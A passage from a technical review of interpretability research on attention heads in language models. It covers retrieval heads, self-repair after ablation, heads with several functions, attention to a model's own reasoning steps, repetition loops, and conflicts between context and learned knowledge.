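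Lin and colleagues then ran each generation step twice, first to find the active heads and then with those heads masked. This hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads chosen from the fixed list or at random. The comparison favours the active heads, because the experimenters chose them knowing which token the model was about to copy.

A separate use of the method avoids this problem. The researchers trained a small network to predict, from the model's internal state, which heads would attend most to the supporting facts at each step of a question-answering task. They then let the model see only the parts of the text that the predicted heads attended to. With five heads chosen anew at each retrieval step, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent for five fixed heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed heads did better, at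 42.8 percent compared with 38.4 percent.

### Do different methods find the same heads?

If retrieval heads were a well-defined part of a model, different detectors should identify the same heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether they do while studying how position information affects these heads. The needles were sentences like the earlier passphrase example, with a code of five random characters.

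One detector measured how often, just before the answer began, a head's highest attention weight fell on the needle. The other measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. By the same measure of overlap, the two detectors' lists of heads had 22 percent in common in Qwen2.5 7B and 47 percent in OLMo 2 7B. For lists of 60 heads each, 22 percent means about 22 shared heads. The number of heads that passed the threshold also varied with the length of the test texts, from 81 to 95 in OLMo.

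Yet masking the 87 heads on one of the OLMo lists reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram found the same contrast in Qwen. A model can depend heavily on one group of heads even if another reasonable detector would identify a rather different group.

Which heads are active also depends on what the model is asked to do. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that the heads active in question answering differed considerably from those active when a model had to cite the right document.

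In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues compared eight tasks across three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each task required extracting facts from companies' annual reports. For each task, they ranked heads by the query-focused method, removed the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

Within a model, heads chosen for one task usually mattered for the others too, which suggests that the tasks share a pool of heads. This does not contradict the earlier result, because these tasks were much more alike than answering a question and citing a document. Across models, the damage from removing each task's heads in one model predicted only 2 to 15 percent of the variation in another. The models were more similar in which tasks suffered, with 18 to 59 percent of the variation in common. Some kinds of fact therefore seem harder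 to retrieve with fewer heads, whichever heads a model uses.

Anand and colleagues also restored the original outputs of the query-focused heads after ablation. This recovered a substantial part of the answer's lost log-probability, and sometimes nearly all of it. Restoring other heads from the same layers did not. So the term "retrieval head" describes a role that some heads play in a given model on a given kind of task, and there is better evidence that the role exists than for any exact list of the heads that play it.

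### Compensation by other heads

The results of masking also depend on whether other heads compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer could take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for many individual heads in late layers, but a small loss usually remained.

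In the needle test, Lin and colleagues found that as they masked more of the active heads, other heads began copying the current token, including several from the fixed top 20. Even so, Llama's accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero when they masked 20 active heads.

Backup heads are hard to find because they do little in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup head above an ordinary head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Removing the three main name-copying heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance grew, raised this to 94 percent.

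Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out where the repair comes from. They used sentences like the Alice-and-Bob example and selected heads with an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' score. For each ablation they split the change in the right name's lead over the wrong one:

loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of rescaling

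"Suppression released" is the weakening of copy suppression described in the previous section. The backup response is the combined change in all remaining heads and feed-forward layers. When the ten strongest retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Released suppression contributed 0.32 logits of this, and the backup response contributed 0.51.

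Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead in each. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the model compensated by 0.55 logits, so the lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the lead was still about 0.38 logits smaller than before.

Copy suppression explains much of the difference. It normally lowers the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so removing it can raise the lead more in the small model. The backup response was also smaller in larger models. A second model family showed a similar trend, though all of these tests used single sentences, not long documents.

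When removing a head also lifts suppression by another head, the model can appear to repair itself even though no head has taken over the missing work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that part of what researchers have called self-repair is opposition already present between heads in the undamaged model.

The ablation method can matter as much as the choice of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a copying task. The first removed a head's result before the output matrix. The second intervened after that matrix, where the results of all the heads in a layer are already mixed together, so only the first isolates a head. The effects of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057).

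### Heads with several functions

Even a reliable list of heads might not divide the model in the right places, because one head can do unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. In ordinary text, it attended in three situations:

- from the second part of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens
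- from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret"
- from one line break to the previous one, which helps to compute the line width

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is evidence that the behaviours are different functions. The researchers still could not fully predict the head's attention. When they changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed.

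Someone who studied this head only on line breaks would give it one label and miss most of what it does. Ablating it would remove all three functions, so a drop in performance on a task would not show which function the task depends on. A retrieval head could have the same problem, since the needle test covers only a narrow part of the text a model processes.

A head with one broad function can also be mistaken for a specialist. This probably happened with the answer-selection head from the previous section, which seemed to specialize in multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a single continuous cloud, which suggests one broad function.

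The explanation of a third head was accurate but incomplete. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text did not clearly fit this pattern, and some were not about places.

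Luger and colleagues want to split such heads into smaller units that each have a single function, and show that the units together reproduce the original head. No method does this reliably yet. Some functions may also be spread over several heads, though the researchers know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They add that heads that often attend over long distances, which matter most for long documents, have received less study than others.

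## Reading back the model's own output

When a model reasons in writing, its attention heads retrieve information that the model generated itself, such as a subtotal from forty lines earlier, in addition to facts that someone else wrote, as in the needle test. Writing a result down changes which parts of the network can use it.

### A sum with and without a written subtotal

Suppose a model with 32 layers has to complete "17 + 25 + 38 =". Each number is one token, and the model adds pairs of numbers in layers 11 to 20. The first addition produces 42 at layer 20, but only inside the residual stream. A head in layer 21 can read this value, even from a later position, but a head in layer 12 cannot, because it reads vectors as they were before the addition. The second addition therefore needs another set of weights for adding somewhere in layers 21 to 32. If the model has none, it has to guess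 or use a memorised answer.

Suppose the model writes "17 + 25 = 42, and 42 + 38 =". Once the software appends "42" to the context, the embedding of "42" enters at the first layer, so layers 11 to 20 can use it like any other number and produce 80. The same weights do both additions and could do a hundred more in the same way.

Writing a token also loses information. If the model gave "42" a probability of 70 percent and "43" a probability of 30 percent, the software might draw "43". The embedding of "43" doesn't record those probabilities, although later heads could still retrieve some of that information from the vectors at the position where the model made the prediction.

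### Masking retrieval heads during written reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested whether written reasoning depends on retrieval heads, using a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions. They used exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions that combine facts from several paragraphs (MuSiQue) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The model either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought). Masking either retrieval heads or random heads hardly affected the direct answers, but masking retrieval heads clearly lowered the scores when the model wrote out its reasoning.

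Wu and colleagues suggest that the direct answers came mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward layers. That is plausible for exam questions but not for GSM8K, where the numbers appear only in the question. Perhaps the model rarely solved those problems without written steps, so masking could not lower its accuracy much.

Written reasoning also gives retrieval more chances to fail. If masking lowers the reliability of each retrieval from 99 to 90 percent, there is little effect on an answer that needs one retrieval. But for a solution that needs ten, the chance that all of them succeed falls from 90 to 35 percent.

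The model typically erred by missing important details in the question and inventing others. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs these heads to retrieve information from the question when it writes out its reasoning, but it does not measure how much the heads retrieve from the model's own earlier steps.

### Which steps the heads read

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied attention to those steps directly. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, and collected 20 of its solutions to ten difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and half were correct.

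For each head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received, on average, from sentences at least four places later. Some heads kept returning to the same few sentences. To find these heads, the researchers used kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest:

kurtosis = mean of (sⱼ − s̄)⁴ / [mean of (sⱼ − s̄)²]²

Here sⱼ is the average attention to sentence j, and s̄ is the mean over all sentences. A head that attends strongly to one sentence out of ten and equally weakly to the other nine has a kurtosis of 8.1, while a head that attends strongly to five and weakly to five has a kurtosis of 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest values receiver heads. Unlike the retrieval score, this measure does not require a head to copy anything.

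Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences that carried out calculations. The measure averages attention over all later sentences, so a subtotal that the model uses only once would score low even if the answer depended on it.

A distilled Llama model with eight billion parameters attended most to the same kinds of sentence. Receiver heads in the Qwen model gave their most-attended sentences up to 1.8 times the share of attention that such sentences got in the base model, which had no reasoning training. The Llama models showed no such difference, so it is unclear whether reasoning training generally strengthens these heads.

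To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers removed them and had the model attempt 32 problems 16 times each. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 256 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 removed, more than a quarter of the model's heads, the gap between the two groups was statistically significant. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for retrieval heads, where masking a few dozen ruined the needle test. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long solution gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads.

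*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a later study of how to make a model's reasoning harder for others to train on, identified receiver heads in a seven-billion-parameter relative of the same model and used their attention to pick out influential sentences.

In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model used its own earlier text to correct itself. The task was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. To check this, it converted the number to decimal and got 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. The model identified the conflict, repeated the conversion, and suggested that the first method had counted a leading zero (6 is 0110 in binary).

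The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the token probabilities in later sentences changed. Blocking the sentence with the first doubt about the figure of 20 markedly affected the sentence that gave 19 and the one with the explanation for the difference. Blocking the sentence containing 419,430 markedly affected the sentences that introduced a recheck of the calculations and confirmed the result.

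### Errors carried forward

The wrong 20 did no lasting harm because the model produced a second result to compare it with. Without such a check, a wrong result becomes the input to the next step. For example, a model that writes "17 + 25 = 43" may then correctly add 38 to 43 and get 81 instead of 80.

Errors can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running sum over many turns. Accuracy at each step declined over time, and mistakes already in the history led to further mistakes, which they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed the effect too. A plausible explanation is that mistakes cluster in training text. A page with three wrong sums probably contains a fourth, so a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to another mistake after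 seeing several.

When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer. This worked because each step needed only the latest total, so the method would not suit a task that depends on older information. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve self-conditioning, but the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they reason before answering.

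*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a simpler task, in which a model writes a counter, reads it back at the next step and adds one. The counter stayed correct where the running sum had failed. But inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the counter much more than it damaged the other work within each step.

### Repetition loops

Sometimes a model repeats the same text until it reaches the length limit. Induction heads could explain why such loops are hard to escape. Suppose each position following an earlier copy of the current phrase adds 20 to the denominator of a head's softmax, and all other positions together add 100. With one earlier copy, the head gives 20/120, or 17 percent, of its attention to the token that continued the phrase. With five copies it gives 50 percent, and with twenty it gives 80 percent. Each cycle adds another copy to the context,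 so the head promotes that token more strongly in the next one.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the beginnings of 16,000 sentences and always chose the most probable next token. The output became repetitive in 82 percent of cases, and the repeated tokens became more probable with each cycle. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads contributed strongly to the loop only from about the second cycle. The same heads were active when the prompt already contained a phrase twice, so they may perform induction once there is an earlier occurrence to match. Other heads contributed in only one of the two conditions, which suggests that loops have more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon estimated the heads' contributions but did not remove any heads.

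In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) took 100 texts in which Llama 3.1 8B had repeated itself and disabled the model's induction heads from the point where the repetition began. Disabling the top 3 percent, or about 31 heads, sharply reduced repetition. Disabling more increased it again, and disabling random heads also reduced it to some extent. Induction heads therefore help sustain repetition in this model, but the effect is not specific to them.

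Removing them also impairs pattern recognition. When the model had to recognise a pattern from ten examples, the share of patterned sequences it labelled correctly fell by 53 to 77 percentage points. Doan and colleagues had better results with "repetition neurons", feed-forward units that become more active when a loop begins. Disabling those in the middle layers reduced repetition with little damage to pattern recognition.

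One proposal is that induction heads detect a repetition and then activate repetition neurons in the last layers, which enforce it. Removing both groups hurt pattern recognition more than removing either one. If the heads worked only through those neurons, removing the heads as well should do little further damage, so the two groups may also act separately. The earlier paper *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) found that the neurons and induction heads were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma 2B, but that their layers did not match closely in Pythia or Llama.

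Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They argued that induction heads cause loops by leaving the other heads little influence on the output. They withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it is no longer usable as evidence.

#### Why reasoning models start to loop

Induction needs an earlier copy to match, so it cannot explain the first repetition. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, traced the start of loops to imperfect learning. They tested reasoning models on problems from a US high-school maths competition, taking the most probable token at each step. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models looped in 76 percent of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and in 37 percent at 32 billion. OpenThinker3, a small model trained on a larger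 model's output, looped in 30 percent of responses, compared with 4 percent for the larger model. If the small model had learned to copy the larger one perfectly, it would not have looped more often.

For example, suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to the beginning 30 percent of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 70 percent evenly and gives each of the five a probability of 14 percent. Going back is now the most probable choice, and the student may choose it every time it returns to the same point. Choosing tokens more randomly reduces looping, but the student still gives the right step too little probability.

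Pipis and colleagues treat a model's growing confidence during a loop as a catalyst. They trained small transformers to find paths through a graph. When one in a thousand training examples contained a loop, the model's probability of repeating itself kept rising once it had started. Without those examples, its probability of going back stayed roughly constant. In this experiment, rereading repeated text strengthened the loop only when the model had learned from its training data that repetition tends to continue.

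For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B looped on 62 percent of them, while Claude Opus 4.1, a commercial model from 2025, looped on about 5 percent with its thinking mode on. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, the repeated text received increasing attention as a loop continued. Duan and colleagues also found that the model often returned to the same ideas in different words before it repeated itself exactly. Literal induction can't account for that early stage, although heads that copy meaning might contribute.

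### Attention to a step and the reason for the answer

A reasoning step that a head attends to may not have caused the answer, because a head can attend strongly to any token but copy little from it. Bogdan and colleagues also generated 100 continuations from each point in a solution, to compare what followed a sentence with what followed a different sentence in its place. The correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. A sentence's position also influences its score, because attention is spread over more text later in the solution, but later sentences are closer to the sentences that follow them.

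Generating new continuations after a sentence is a better test of its causal effect than making the model answer immediately. In the base-16 problem, the sentence where the model decided to convert to decimal greatly increased the share of correct final answers. The researchers missed this effect when they made the model answer right after that sentence, before it had written the conversion. This suggests the model needed the written calculation to reach the right answer.

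Even a step that affects the answer may not give the real reason for it. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is B, and the model writes an argument for B that never mentions the hint. Later heads may read the argument, and deleting it may change the answer, but the model argued for B because of the hint. Bogdan and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. They also cite studies in which researchers deleted or rewrote many reasoning sentences with limited effect on accuracy.

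Editing a value the model has written can show whether the model uses it. If someone changes "42" to "43" in the earlier sum and the model answers 81, it used the written subtotal. If it still answers 80, it may have noticed the error or added the original three numbers again. The model could attend strongly to the subtotal and still give either answer.

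## When the context contradicts learned knowledge

A prompt can contain a statement that conflicts with what the model learned in training, as in "The capital of Norway is Rome. Q: What is the capital of Norway? A:". The context gives "Rome", while the weights store "Oslo". Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and the better answer depends on the situation. Someone who supplies an up-to-date document wants the model to follow it, but a model that reads false claims on a web page should sometimes keep to what it learned.

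Inside the model, the two answers compete as logits. Suppose that one attention head copies "Rome" from the first sentence. Another fetches "Oslo" from the vector at "Norway", where earlier layers have added facts about the country. The rest of the model also favours "Oslo" a little:

| Contribution from | Logit of "Oslo" | Logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Head that recalls | 2 | 0 |
| Head that copies | 0 | 3.5 |
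| Rest of the model | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4.5 |

If these are the only candidates, "Oslo" has a probability of 62 percent. Disabling the recalling head lowers the total for "Oslo" to 3 and leaves "Rome" at 4.5, so "Rome" has a probability of 82 percent. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 instead changes its contribution from 2 to −1.4 and raises "Rome" to 95 percent. When the two totals are this close, a modest change to one head reverses the answer.

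### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested Pythia 1.4B on 62,992 prompts that each stated a false capital for a country. They made the prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. The model answered with the capital stated in the prompt 26 percent of the time and with the one it had learned in training 43 percent of the time.

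Direct logit attribution identified heads that consistently pushed towards either the stored answer or the context's. The most effective was a "memory head" in layer 15. On 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory, multiplying this head's value vectors by −0.7 changed 86 percent of the answers to the context's. On the full set of prompts, the context's answers rose to 86.2 percent and the stored ones fell to 4 percent. Shifting answers towards memory was much harder, as amplifying the same head raised the stored answers only from 43 to 50 percent.

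The head seems to have supplied geographical knowledge in particular. Its OV circuit mostly promoted place names. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to facts from other fields, answers from memory and answers from the context both became rarer and invalid answers became more common, so the head did not work as a general switch between the two.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how the stored answer and the false answer in the prompt reach the last position in GPT-2 XL. They blocked that position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. Information about the question arrived first, and information about the answer followed in the middle and late layers. When the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the stored answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in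 the false statement made the stored answer less likely. Both answers therefore reached the last position through attention, the false answer from the false capital and the stored answer largely from the country's name.

Jin and colleagues found memory heads in the late layers that favoured the stored answer, and context heads that favoured the one in the text. These resemble the parametric and in-context heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues later ranked. On average across eight models, disabling selected context heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and disabling memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

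Other prompts contained both a true and a false statement about the capital. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied the answer from the text instead of recalling it from the country's name. An answer that matches what the model learned in training may therefore still have come from the context.

### Heads that switch roles

Most of these experiments used a single false sentence. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, added a harder version, in which a whole paragraph of coherent text supports the false answer. They disabled the heads of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model one at a time. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence version:

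| Layer and head | Change with a false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads worked against the context's answer when the context gave a false sentence, but the last two supported it when the context gave a false paragraph. Removing those two in the paragraph case made the stored answer more likely, by 0.09 and 0.07. A label such as "memory head" may therefore apply to only one form of conflict.

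Li and colleagues use a two-layer model to show how one head can do both jobs. Its second-layer head can perform induction, which gives the context's answer. It can also attend to a token that names a subject and write the stored fact about it. If C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends in these two cases, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the two answers, the stored answer wins when

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

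With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is 7.4, so the model gives the context's answer. But induction depends on the previous-token head in the first layer. Disabling that head makes the second-layer head give the stored answer instead. An experimenter who classed both heads as context heads and removed them would lose the stored answer too. Li and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces a second-layer head of this kind.

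Interventions interfered with each other in the Gemma model as well. With false paragraphs, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24. Disabling the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although disabling each of the ten alone had raised the probability.

One remedy, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), first runs the model unchanged and saves the outputs of a few chosen heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of those outputs at the same heads, using a negative factor where a head should count for less. Because the saved outputs come from the first run, changing an early head does not alter what the method adds or subtracts at a later one. JuICE uses only heads that helped in every form of conflict, and four examples were enough to choose them.

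The table gives the Gemma model's accuracy, in percent, averaged over six kinds of fact, where the stored answer is the correct one:

| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Earlier pruning method | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

In Llama 2 7B, the pruning method by Jin and colleagues nearly matched JuICE on false sentences (82.0 percent compared with 82.5) but fell well behind on false paragraphs (54.5 percent compared with 83.0). The heads for JuICE were chosen using only the capitals task, but they also worked for facts about athletes, books and companies.

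JuICE can also make a model favour the context. On five tests where the correct answer comes from the context, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0 to 66.2 percent. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the model should follow the context or its learned knowledge, because JuICE does not assess whether a document is right.

### Tokens that gain probability by appearing

Text in the prompt can influence a model's predictions even when, unlike the false statement in a knowledge conflict, it doesn't answer the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that tokens become more likely merely because they have appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. After a sentence about Canada's capital, "Ottawa" became a more likely answer to a question about the colour of mangoes. A single random word, such as "Promotion", also became more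 likely when it was placed before the question. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, such tokens typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt could multiply it by 10 to 100.

Literal induction needs an earlier copy of the current token, which a single random word does not provide. The copy-suppression heads described earlier work against the increase. Meaning still affects the size of the increase, since false statements such as "Japan is in Africa" had a stronger effect than true ones. A related sentence can even help. Llama 3.1 8B tended to continue a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football", but adding a sentence about Russian to the prompt made "Spanish" more likely than either.

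To find the heads involved, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch and optimised the settings by gradient descent. The objective rewarded a larger lead of the correct token over the distracting one and penalised every head that was off. Unlike ablating heads one at a time, this search accounts for interactions between heads. They ran it for 15 relations, such as a country's currency or a company's headquarters, and each run turned off between 30 and 110 heads, or 3 to 11 percent of the total.

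For countries and capitals, the search chose 36 heads. Disabling them changed the average logits on new test prompts as follows:

| Token | All heads, no context | All heads, distracting context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, distracting context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Lead of correct token | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |

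With all heads on, the distracting sentence cut the correct token's lead by 3.07 logits, which multiplied the distracting token's probability relative to the correct token's by about 22. With the 36 heads off, the distracting sentence hardly changed the distracting token's logit, while the related sentence still raised the correct token's logit. The correct token ranked first throughout on these prompts, despite entrainment. Turning the heads off reduced performance on spelling correction and translation from examples by at most about 3 percent.

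The heads can favour tokens that are not in the prompt, as well as repeated ones. When a prompt stated that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for Nigeria's, "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, was the second most likely answer and "Moscow" the fourth. Disabling the heads dropped "Berlin" to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th.

Niu and colleagues found a different list of heads for each relation and concluded that the heads were specific to relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, dispute this. They searched for heads in Llama 3.1 8B separately for each of 19 relations and once for all of them mixed together, keeping the top 80 heads each time. On average, a relation's list shared 33 heads with the mixed list, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads on the mixed list, 75 were on at least one relation's list.

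Zheng and Shi measured success by dividing the lead that the correct token gained when heads were disabled by the lead it had lost to the distraction. Disabling the 80 heads that appeared on the most lists gave 1.35, while disabling rarely found heads gave 0.08. A value above 1 means that the ablation did more than undo the distraction, so it is important to check for side effects. Disabling the mixed list left ordinary fact completion almost intact, while disabling the lists for single relations did more damage. A list also worked better on closely related relations than on unrelated ones, so the heads are partly shared across relations.

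In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and Chu extended the idea to whole sentences. Across 26 models, a sentence became more likely as an answer after appearing in the prompt, even if it was false. The effect was weaker in larger models, and disabling a shared set of 2 to 4 percent of the heads reduced it. But their measure averages over all the tokens of the repeated sentence, so it may partly reflect ordinary induction, which can predict the rest of the sentence once its first words match the earlier copy.

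### What decides which source wins

Published results differ widely on how readily models give up a learned answer when the text contradicts it. In a 2021 study, models kept the learned answer about 47 percent of the time, while in a 2024 study they adopted the answer in the text about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies tested different situations: a model may just read a contradicting document, it may already have committed to an answer, or the task may specify which source to use.

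To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works. In the first situation, a short false statement preceded the question. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the next message presented the false statement as a new source that disagreed. The third used 100 questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" refer to the thirds of the questions whose subjects had the fewest and the most Wikipedia page views:

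| Model | Statement only, obscure | Statement only, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

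When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. Instructions therefore made the largest difference, though DeepSeek and Llama followed the instruction to ignore the document much less reliably. Gemini rarely kept its own answer in the second situation but did so when told to, which suggests that it follows documents by default but still has access to what it learned. DeepSeek's figures after its own answer are lower partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of those cases.

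The framework holds that the quality of the document matters most in the first situation and the strength of the stored fact in the second. The claim about document quality rests on a comparison of earlier studies, because Jeripity Venkata's own documents were all short assertions. The results for famous subjects also need care, because the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases there was no correct stored answer to override. In a version that told Llama its earlier answer, the model adopted the false answer 83 percent of the time if its earlier answer was wrong and 57 percent if it was right.

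In the second situation, the model's earlier answer is also in the context, so attention heads can copy it without recalling the fact again. But its presence alone doesn't explain the model's resistance to the false answer. GPT-5.5 switched to it 98.2 percent of the time when a single message reported the model's earlier answer, and 84.0 percent of the time when that earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation.

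Small changes to a prompt can matter just as much. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, as Yu and colleagues had found, and the rank correlation between model size and the share of stored answers was 0.53. This was partly because small models had nothing to recall. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single book's author, even when the prompt did not contradict the fact.

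Yu and colleagues had also found that models answer from memory rather than the context more often for countries that are common in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues saw this clearly in 17 of the 31 models they tested, but not in Qwen3 14B or 32B. The Qwen3 models were trained on far more text than the older models, so they may have learned enough about even rare countries. Alternatively, the general word frequencies that Fouilhé and colleagues used may not reflect Qwen3's training data.

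Post-training had no consistent effect on the share of stored answers. Across all six kinds of fact, it lowered that share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning version of Ministral 3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral 3.

The prompt's wording could reverse the outcome. After the same false statement, Qwen3 14B never preferred the stored answer when the prompt used the question-and-answer format. It preferred the stored answer 71 percent of the time when the prompt ended with a bare "The capital of Norway is", and 95 percent of the time when "Of course" came before that. Induction heads can't be the whole explanation in this model, because literal induction should favour "Rome" most strongly in the bare version, which repeats the opening of the false statement word for word.

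Adding a coherent passage that supported the false statement also raised the share of context answers in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the Pythia models, making the false statement twice instead of once raised that share to between 85 and 97 percent.

Unrelated text had less predictable effects. With 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B gave the context's answer 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. The same text lowered Qwen3 4B's rate by 28 percentage points.

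Fouilhé and colleagues also negated the false statement (the capital is *not* the named city), which removes the contradiction. This lowered the preference for that city by 42 points in Pythia 12B but had little effect in the 160-million-parameter version. The small model is apparently more likely to output a name that has appeared in the prompt regardless of the sentence's meaning, as in entrainment.

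### Unfaithful answers from accurate documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Even when the documents are accurate, the model sometimes contradicts them or adds claims they do not support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) investigates the cause in Llama 2 7B, using responses that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful.

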